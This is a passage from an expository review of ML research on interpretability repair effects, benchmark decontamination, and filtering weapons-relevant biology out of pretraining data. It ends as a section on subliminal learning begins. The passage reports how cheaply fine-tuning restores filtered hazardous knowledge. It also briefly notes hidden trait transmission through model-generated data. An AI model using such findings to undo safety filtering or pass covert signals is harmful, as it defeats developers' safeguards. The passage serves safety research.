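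They therefore varied the signal gradually. Four models judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons, the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the core's activity anywhere between its value for a true statement and its value for a matching false one. On their scale, a dose λ of 1 is the intact model, 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is the value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

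E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, *own* is the contribution at the midpoint and γ is the slope. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, *own* is −1.79 and γ is −1.16, so it contributes −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79 when the core carries no signal. A researcher who only switched the signal off would record 1.16 of repair from this neuron, even though it still opposes the right answer.

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines predicted intermediate doses fairly well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's higher figure, because moving a signal towards its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the final vector as ablation does.

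This is good evidence that many components respond gradually, but weaker evidence that they are not spares, because a spare could also contribute more in proportion to what is missing. Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight, even one that supports the right answer in the intact model and supports it more as the core weakens. When they repeated the test on GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, all with negative slopes. But five of the seven were backup name movers and one was an ordinary name mover. The suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues had described had the steepest slope, about seven times the next.

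The study is also limited because it covers one main task and the researchers chose components whose associated words concerned truth or falsity. A curve predicted the intermediate doses better than the straight line did.

### Evidence that separates spares from counterweights

In the invented example, head B behaves like a spare and head C like a counterweight. A common test is to ablate head A while freezing another head at its original output. Freezing B at +0.5 lowers the final score by 0.4, and freezing C at −0.8 lowers it by 0.5. The test shows that both heads help compensate for the loss of A, but it doesn't distinguish the spare from the counterweight.

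After head A is removed, removing B lowers the score by a further 0.9, while removing C raises it by 0.3. The contributions of B and C in the intact network also have opposite signs.

By this standard, the backup name movers are real spares. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Together, the eight backups already supported the right name before the ablation, and their direct contribution rose from +0.57 to +1.68 afterwards. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance when the researchers held normalisation fixed, so normalisation doesn't explain most of that increase.

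Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads are not only spares but also move names in other kinds of text. They suggest that several heads can move names, and that the earliest one to do so signals to the others that the job is done. When they gave the backups the vector that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names too. This explanation doesn't cover every head, because some that perform other basic tasks don't seem to have replacements.

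Apparent repair could also be an accident of the damage, because ablation gives later parts of the model inputs they never normally receive. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the backups no longer stood out. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the missing block computed rather than the size of the disturbance.

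The balance between spares and counterweights can vary between models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the name task in six Pythia models. They removed a similar amount of direct contribution from each and then froze the heads that had responded. These are the results for the smallest and largest models:

| Fall in the margin between the names | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
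|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Other parts free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Backup heads frozen | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Backup and suppressing heads frozen | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The small model repaired slightly more than all of the damage, while the large model repaired about a third. Freezing the backup heads made little difference in the small model, where most of the repair disappeared only when the suppressing heads were frozen too. The backup heads mattered more in the large model. The backup group consists of heads whose contribution rose, so it may include some weaker suppressing heads.

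### When a part seems not to matter

When switching off a component has a small total effect, the component may be irrelevant, a backup may have replaced it, or a component that normally counteracts it may have weakened. In the last case, the small effect understates what the component contributed to the intact model, but the model need not hold a second copy of the content it supplied. If the counteracting component can only stop subtracting, it can restore no more than it normally subtracts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues found that the suppressing heads normally subtract 0.41 from the margin, so they could restore at most 0.41 by becoming inactive.

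If a spare component takes over when the original is switched off, the content is still available. This matters when the goal is to delete a fact, because unlearned facts can return after later edits. Removing the content requires finding the spares too, and testing components one at a time is a poor way to do that. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant spare can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when researchers test each component separately in the intact network. Ranking heads by how much damage removing each one did on its own identified the known backups with an AUC of only 0.60. Ranking them by how much that damage grew once the name movers were gone raised the AUC to 0.94.

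Rushing and Nanda think partial repair will rarely hide the most important heads on ordinary text, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. On a narrow task, repair can hide them completely. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) describes ten small transformers trained to sort. In one of them, removing the components in a chosen group one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing the whole group at once lowered it from 73% to zero.

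## Passages and test questions deleted from training text

Spare components make it hard to delete content from a finished network, so developers often delete text before training instead. They do this for copyright and privacy reasons, and to keep test questions out of the training data. Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions, and a model trained on those questions may score higher than its ability warrants. Removing them from the training data is called *decontamination*.

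Training sets can contain trillions of words, so software has to find the text to delete. Most of this software compares wording, so it misses passages that express the same content in different words.

### Three ways to match text

Suppose a developer wants to delete the sentence "The council approved the new bridge on Monday after a long debate." The training data also contains a near-copy with "lengthy" in place of "long", and a paraphrase: "On Monday, following lengthy discussion, councillors gave the new bridge the go-ahead."

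Exact matching searches for the whole sentence and misses both. *N-gram* matching searches for any shared run of n tokens (words or word fragments). If each word is one token, the original has eight five-token runs, and the near-copy shares six of them.

Near-duplicate hashing reduces each text to a short fingerprint and compares fingerprints to estimate how similar two texts are overall. The similarity it estimates is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct runs the texts share divided by the number that appear in either. A common threshold for deletion is 0.8.

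| Compared with the original | Exact match | Shared runs of five | Jaccard similarity, runs of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | No | 6 of 8 | 0.67 |
| Paraphrase | No | None | 0.05 |

Changing one word is enough to push a short sentence below the threshold but would hardly matter in a long document, so hashing is better at finding repeated web pages than repeated sentences. An n-gram match with n = 3 would catch the paraphrase, because both sentences contain "the new bridge", but it would also delete unrelated sentences that contain that phrase.

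Developers mostly decontaminate training text by matching n-grams, which are runs of consecutive tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes a typical system. The system looks for runs of eight tokens from a test question, extends each match as far as it will go, and scores the overlap, with rare runs counting for more. If the score is high enough, it deletes the whole training document. The developers acknowledge that this won't find paraphrased or translated questions.

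### Passages that came back after retraining

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether deleting a passage stops a model from reproducing it. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. When they gave it the first 25 tokens of every document, it produced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases.

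The team deleted these 50-token passages wherever they appeared in the training data. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data, then gave it the same 25-token openings. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

They repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch of text that shared a shorter run with one of the passages:

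| Shared run that triggers deletion | Training text deleted | Deleted passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact match) | 0.05% | 40% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

Three other models, with about 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

Many of the passages that survived exact filtering had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. One such passage was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Other web pages quoted it with a comma missing or a few words left out, so they didn't match all 50 tokens, but the model could still learn the standard wording from them.

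Other passages survived through shorter overlaps. One website introduces thousands of topics with the same sentences about "a selection of articles", changing only the topic's name. The filter deletes text that shares 20 tokens in a row with a passage, but the fixed wording between two mentions of the topic can be shorter than that. A model can therefore learn the template from the other pages and copy the topic from the prompt.

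The strictest filter left mostly text that a model can predict without having seen a copy, such as the ten times table, the letters of the alphabet and a list of consecutive dates. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the remaining passages to two models trained on different text. The share of passages that these models could also complete rose as the filter became stricter.

The researchers found no case in which the model had composed a deleted passage without a similar text or an obvious pattern to follow. But searching for similar texts took a lot of resources, so they did it for only a few randomly chosen passages that the model could still produce after their deletion.

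Liu and colleagues' 40% figure covers only passages that the first model could already recite, and models tend to memorise text that appears many times. The passages were also all openings of documents, and web pages often open with standard headings and templates. A model trained without a paragraph from the middle of an obscure novel would probably be much less likely to recite it.

### Why no single run length works

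Liu and colleagues call a passage an *n-gram member* of a data set if it shares at least one run of n tokens with any text in the set. None of the passages was a member of the filtered data by this definition, yet the model could still produce some of them. The definition misses near-copies when n is large, but lowering n makes it count huge amounts of unrelated text as copies, and the five-token filter deleted almost a third of the training data.

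They also showed that someone could exploit the definition deliberately. They took three recent texts that were very unlikely to be in the models' training data, including part of a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In one method, they replaced tokens at random positions with random tokens, so each version shared only short runs with the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce a text exactly when fine-tuned on versions with about half their tokens replaced. The gaps fell in different places, so the versions together contained the whole text even though no single version did. Cutting the text into short overlapping pieces worked much less well.

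Liu and colleagues conclude from this that choosing a different n would not solve the problem. Making the altered versions required the original text, so the training data contained information about that text even though an n-gram search would not find it. They argue that a definition of membership should consider how the data was prepared as well as which strings it contains.

Their results also weaken a common argument about benchmarks. For *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers deleted every row of training text that shared a 13-word run with their test questions, retrained their models, and concluded that a model trained this way "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on". The filter makes it unlikely that the model memorised most of the questions from exact copies, but it leaves paraphrases in the data.

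### Test questions in other words

Allowing similar words to match finds a few more copies than exact matching does. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens of web text for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 questions. Allowing similar words flagged 36 more, 29 of which the team confirmed by hand. One test question was to find the larger of two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The web text contained the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution. But this search compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

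Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for a much broader kind of copy. They call a training example a *semantic duplicate* of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, even if the two are worded differently.

They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total, from the published training data for the language model Olmo 3. Software represented each question and each piece of training text as a vector and found the closest matches. A language model then judged up to 100 matches per question from each of five data sets, and a stronger model rechecked the matches it accepted.

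The team found semantic duplicates for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. They then tested how many of the duplicate pairs standard filters would have removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared string of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared run of 13 tokens (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
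| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Near-duplicate hashing with a 13-token check | 0.1% | 0% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The filters would probably do better on raw text, because the Olmo team had already removed some of the copies that are easiest to detect. But Spiesberger and colleagues still found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for one stage of fine-tuning. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

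The researchers describe their figures for CodeForces and MBPP as lower bounds, since they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates when compared with the researchers' own labels, which could make the figures too high. At an error rate of 5%, a judge given 100 unrelated texts would accept at least one more than 99% of the time. The second check should have removed many of these errors. Duplicates of MBPP problems were so common that the MBPP figure is probably about right, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

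A filter can find more paraphrases if it also uses a language model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one that shortlists training examples by shared n-grams and similarity of meaning to test questions, then uses a language model to judge each pair. To test it, the developers planted more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. The model identified 87.5% of the altered versions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged only one unrelated example.

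When they ran the filter on their own fine-tuning data, it removed 20,671 examples, which matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. That share is far lower than those Spiesberger and colleagues found, partly because the filter removes only examples that the judge rates as severely contaminated.

Developers also create paraphrases deliberately, because rewriting good text is an easy way to get more training data. In the public web data used for *K2-Horizon*, about three quarters of the tokens came from rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs based on web pages. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of web text translated into 36 languages. For a training experiment, its developers removed test questions from the English originals before using the translations. Filtering the English first is sensible because one deletion prevents dozens of translated copies, but any question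 the filter misses will reappear in every language.

### Whether the duplicates raise scores

Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates with 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They divided the mysteries into two halves and made four semantic duplicates of each mystery in one half. For each duplicate, they changed one or more clues that don't affect the solution and had a language model write a new story. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were these duplicates. For comparison, they also trained models with no duplicates and with exact copies. The table shows accuracy on the other half of the mysteries, which had no duplicates in the training data:

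| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates of some mysteries raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points on other mysteries that had no duplicates in the training text. Deleting every version of one question would therefore not remove what a model learns about it from versions of other questions.

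The researchers call this amount of duplication realistic, but that is debatable. They estimated from MBPP that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question. MBPP's exercises are very simple, so duplicates of them are unusually common, and the Olmo data the researchers searched contained no duplicates of MuSR. They also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, which made one in 20 training examples a MuSR-style mystery, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

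To test whether similar text was enough, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the closest matches that were not duplicates. This produced no clear gain on MuSR or MBPP, and accuracy on ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. They conclude that duplication caused the gains, not similarity of topic. The evidence is weak for MuSR, because even the closest matches in Olmo's data were not much like the mysteries. New mysteries with different clues and solutions would have been a better comparison.

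The effect also varied between benchmarks. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates alone. Accuracy on unseen questions rose by about 20 points on MuSR and seven on MBPP. On ZebraLogic, training on reworded puzzles made almost no difference, and training on puzzles that combined three kinds of change lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

### Where a copy ends and general knowledge begins

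Some semantic duplicates are plainly copies. For example, Olmo's fine-tuning data contained a shortened version of a CodeForces problem about Alice and Bob taking turns to eat cakes, with the same characters, rules and numerical limits. The model would lose almost no general knowledge if the shortened version were deleted.

But 63% of the CodeForces duplicates shared only an algorithm with the test question, as did 43% of a sample of the MBPP duplicates. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the same textbook algorithm solves both. Deleting every example of that algorithm would make the model worse at programming.

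Another MBPP exercise asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function in another programming language that uses the formula ⁴⁄₃πr³. (The function appears to be wrong, because integer division in that language would round 4/3 down to 1, but the judge accepted it as a duplicate.) Deleting the function would make little difference if the formula remained in geometry textbooks. Similarly, a model that can multiply doesn't need a copy of the times table in Liu and colleagues' experiment to reproduce it.

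How much text to delete depends on the reason for deleting it. Copyright mainly protects wording, so matching n-grams is a reasonable start. Someone who wants to remove a private fact has to remove paraphrases too, but can leave other text on the same subject. For a benchmark, the choice depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Similar exercises can stay in the training text if the benchmark tests whether a model can write simple programs, but not if it tests whether the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

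Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a second, related benchmark. If training raises both scores, the model has probably learned something general. For example, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Training on MuSR duplicates did not raise the score on a second set of detective stories, which suggests a narrower gain. But Olmo 3 scored only 28% on those stories, compared with about 24% for random guessing, so they may have been too hard to show any improvement.

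## A hazardous subject filtered out of pretraining data

Deleting a test question from training text often doesn't stop a model from learning the method, because a lot of other text teaches it. Researchers have had more success removing a whole specialised subject, such as the biology most relevant to weapons. They do this mainly to protect *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and alter. A little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, but if the model never learned the subject, the user has to supply the knowledge.

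### Two filters for biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers on the test's topics. The second uses a small language model, trained on labelled examples, to clear the flagged documents that look harmless.

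The list flagged 8.4% of the 410 million web documents for the main part of pretraining, and 9.4% of the documents for a final part that contained more science. For one model, the team deleted everything the list flagged. For others, they also used the second stage, which reduced the share deleted from the final part to 5.0%. All the models trained on the same amount of text, and even the most complex filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

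| Filtering | Biology, choosing from a list | Biology, each answer rated alone | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| List only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List only, then both stages in the final part | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing scores 25% on the biology questions. Filtering lowered the models' scores to about that level when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others, but they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when they could choose from a list.

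Some of that remaining advantage may be skill at multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio, and the team had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without being shown the question. The team also fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. This often raised their scores, perhaps because even false text made the models familiar with the field's concepts.

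Even the unfiltered model had limited expertise, since the team trained it only until it scored 50% on the full test. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a fairly weak model from learning the subject, but this is harder with a model that would otherwise learn much more.

The filter also deleted a lot of harmless text. In a labelled test set, the list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share must be lower in ordinary web text, where relevant documents are rarer. When the team made the second stage stricter, it confirmed only 0.9% of the main documents, about a ninth of those the list had flagged.

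Filtering by topic removes neighbouring biology along with the target, including paraphrases that a search for exact wording would miss. This excess removal probably helps explain why the filtering succeeded. The general tests showed no clear harm, but they contain so little specialised biology that they would barely detect its loss.

### How much fine-tuning it takes to relearn the subject

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the subject by fine-tuning them on two passes through 24,453 relevant papers, about 300 million tokens in 10,000 steps. For comparison, they used *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal vectors when the subject comes up. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards of this kind.

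Another of their tests better separates removal from suppression. They fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject. The circuit-breaking models quickly regained their biology knowledge, so that knowledge must still have been in their weights. The filtered models' biology scores did not change.

Resistance to 10,000 steps is less impressive given how little those steps cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little, but argue that the real obstacle is obtaining suitable text. They point out that WMDP's data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That figure includes writing the test questions, so it overstates the cost of the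 text, but a dangerous collection could be harder to assemble than this harmless one.

Maiwald and colleagues found less resistance to fine-tuning in models that predict missing parts of proteins rather than words. They left viral proteins out of the training data and tested models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost about $80 at most. By the usual estimate of training compute, this fine-tuning took less than half a percent of the compute used to pretrain the largest model.

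If an attacker teaches the model the filtered subject by training it on text about that subject, this doesn't show that the filter missed anything, because the model could have learned it all from the attacker's text. The amount of text the attacker needs is more informative. If it is nearly as much as the model would need to learn the subject from scratch, the filter left little of the subject in the pretraining data.

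Even that measure reflects more than missing information, which does not by itself make relearning slow. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also added training steps that deliberately raised the model's error on medicine. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the resulting billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. Filtering had already removed the medical text from normal training, so the added steps must have caused the extra delay by making the model harder to teach.

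### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models answered well when they had the relevant abstract, because they could still read and reason about biology.

Circuit breaking worked better here. Models with that safeguard often failed to give the answer even when the prompt contained it. The team recommends combining circuit breaking with filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise ranks filtering among the most durable defences available but warns against relying on it alone.

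O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so for a model that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds. The model's ability to use text it is given is also useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give trusted users a database on the subject and withhold it from everyone else.

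### Deleting words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or delete each one entirely. An article about growing vegetables in water may contain one sentence about food poisoning. If the filter is meant to remove medical content, keeping the article leaves that sentence in the training data, while deleting the article also removes the unrelated text.

Models can learn from such fragments. Researchers could get some basic French out of GPT-2, even though it trained on English documents that only occasionally contained French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, a demanding test because the two subjects overlap.

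A small language model classifies each token using the words on both sides, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of filtering out the medical tokens. In *masking*, the model being trained still reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, it isn't trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces them in the text. Masking keeps the sentence intact but lets the model learn something about medical words from their context.

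They compared filtering by token with filtering by document in models with 521 million parameters, varying how much text each filter deleted from 3% to 50% of tokens. When both filters reduced performance on medicine equally, filtering by token did less damage to performance on biology.

The advantage was much larger in their biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. They calculated that an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth as much training to predict medical text as badly as a model trained with document filtering, and about a seven-thousandth as much to match one trained with token removal. The second figure probably relies on extending a trend, because the range of model sizes they trained seems too narrow to measure a ratio of 7,000 directly.

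Prediction error also makes token filtering look more effective, because a model that is never trained to predict medical words will predict them badly whatever it knows. Exam questions are a fairer test, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on non-medical subjects and a slight loss on biology. In free-form answers, one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

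### Training a subject into removable weights

Instead of deleting text about a subject, a developer can train on it but confine what the model learns to a few weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version *selective gradient masking*. In a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. They then trained it on Wikipedia, treating each article according to its label:

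| Article | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as safe | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training with the reserved weights switched off teaches the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of biology and leave its other abilities intact.

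The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missed labels. Once the reserved weights start to specialise in biology, they respond most strongly to biology text, so even an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those weights. With an ordinary filter, the model learns normally from any document the filter misses.

Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate, since most of its words don't appear in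 the English stories.

Biology overlaps more with other subjects. On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than a strict filter that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and it kept more knowledge of those subjects. But it needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that scales further. It adds a small separate module for each subject, so that a developer can switch subjects on or off for different users. The paper tests the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out the subject. When only part of the text had labels, switching off the module removed the subject far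 better than filtering did.

Token filtering is more sensitive to labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more of the doubtful tokens, but this makes the model worse at everything else. However, it is easier to train a good classifier from poor labels when working with tokens. A stronger token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels outperformed the weaker classifier, while a stronger document classifier trained the same way did worse than the weaker one.

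Both teams compared their methods with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representations of the unwanted subject. The table shows how much text on the subject it took to bring each model up to an ordinary model's performance, as a multiple of the amount needed after RMU.

| Method | Tested by | Text needed to relearn, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Rathi and Radford | 1.5 |
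| Token masking | Rathi and Radford | 3 |
| Token removal | Rathi and Radford | 13 |
| Filtering biology articles | Shilov and colleagues | 6.5 |
| Filtering biology and related articles | Shilov and colleagues | 7 |
| Reserved weights | Shilov and colleagues | 7 |

The two teams' results aren't directly comparable because they used different models, subjects and attacks. Document filtering was slightly better than unlearning in one study and more than six times better in the other, so the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* shouldn't count as a general rule.

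In the Wikipedia experiment, biology articles made up about 137 million tokens of the original training text. After the reserved weights were removed, the model needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up, about two thirds as many as in the original text. After RMU, it needed only 13 million, about a tenth. The RMU model still had most of its biology knowledge, while the model without its reserved weights had to relearn much of it.

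### Inferring a subject from scattered hints

Even a perfect filter for a subject might leave hints about it in text on other subjects, and a model might combine them. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this ability by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". The five codes stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but none of the examples included this information.

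The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances. They trained the model on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. When asked to name the city, it was right 56% of the time on average. It could also use the answer, for example to pick a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

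The model seems to have made this inference during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 did no better than it would have without them.

The ability was unreliable. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities, so the researchers chose famous cities for the main test. In another task, the model saw inputs and outputs of simple functions. It could often write down a function such as "add 14", but it struggled with more complicated ones. It did badly when each set of examples came from one of two unnamed functions and it had to identify the pair. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted.

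Later work with newer models also had mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. One answered only in German, another gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and the third favoured words beginning with a vowel. The researchers then showed the models examples of a chatbot's behaviour and asked for its name. The models mostly failed, and the only clear success was GPT-4o identifying the German-speaking chatbot.

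All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer. Their successes don't translate directly to a filtered subject either. GPT-3.5 had already learned facts about Paris, such as its location, country and food, and only had to match a code to the city, whereas a model trained without the subject would have no such facts to draw on. The function task is closer to building new knowledge, because the model could also recover rules such as "add 883" that were probably rare in its training data, but these rules are very simple. The examples were also unusually helpful, because thousands of them described the same hidden fact under the same label.

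The filtering experiments offer a more direct test, because their training data still contained whatever hints the filters had missed. *Deep Ignorance* kept more than 90% of the documents, but its models scored near chance when they had to rate each biology answer alone. Two other studies, one by Rathi and Radford and one by Roland and colleagues, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. If larger models were filling in the missing subject from hints, the gap should have shrunk. But the largest models in these two studies had only 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable ones.

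### What makes a subject removable

A specialised vocabulary makes a subject easier to find. A list of technical terms caught 98% of the relevant biology papers, but no list of words would catch every text that teaches a common programming method. How well removal works also depends on how much of the subject's content appears in text that has to stay. Roland and colleagues removed some topics from a collection of children's stories. A model that had never seen the stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model that was 65% of the way through training. Stories on different topics use much the same language, so the model learned most of the missing content from the others. Medicine has far more content of its own, and filtering out medical documents set the largest model back to about a thirtieth of its training.

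Filtering viral proteins out of the protein models' training data worked much better for some virus families than for others. On a test of predicting how mutations affect proteins, most of the drop in performance came from a single family, and performance on some others barely changed. Non-viral proteins probably contain enough of the same patterns to make up for the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues' broadest filter also removed close relatives of the viral proteins, but distant ones remained.

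O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar reason that filtering works better for scientific knowledge than for toxic language. Precise facts come from a small number of documents. Rudeness and willingness to help with harmful requests require little special knowledge, and a model can learn them from many kinds of text. In other researchers' experiments, models trained with less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

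A filtered subject is also harder to reconstruct when doing so takes a long chain of inference. Some facts follow from general knowledge in one or two steps, but others depend on a series of experimental results that a model can't work out from a textbook. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. The city task was much easier because thousands of distances supported one answer, so errors in individual distances hardly mattered. Long chains should become less of an obstacle as models get better at writing out and checking their reasoning, or at searching for a missing step.

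When a hazardous subject fills only a small part of the training text, a developer can easily filter it out and lose little else. But anyone who has the filtered sources can also teach the subject back to the model with little training. Filtering therefore protects best when those sources are hard to obtain, and much less when they are public papers that a user can download.

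## Traits filtered out of training data written by another model

Filtering out biology can work because text about biology is recognisable. But much training text now comes from other AI models, and it can pass on a trait unrelated to its subject. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could acquire another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the other model had generated. They called this *subliminal learning* and published the work in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

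### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

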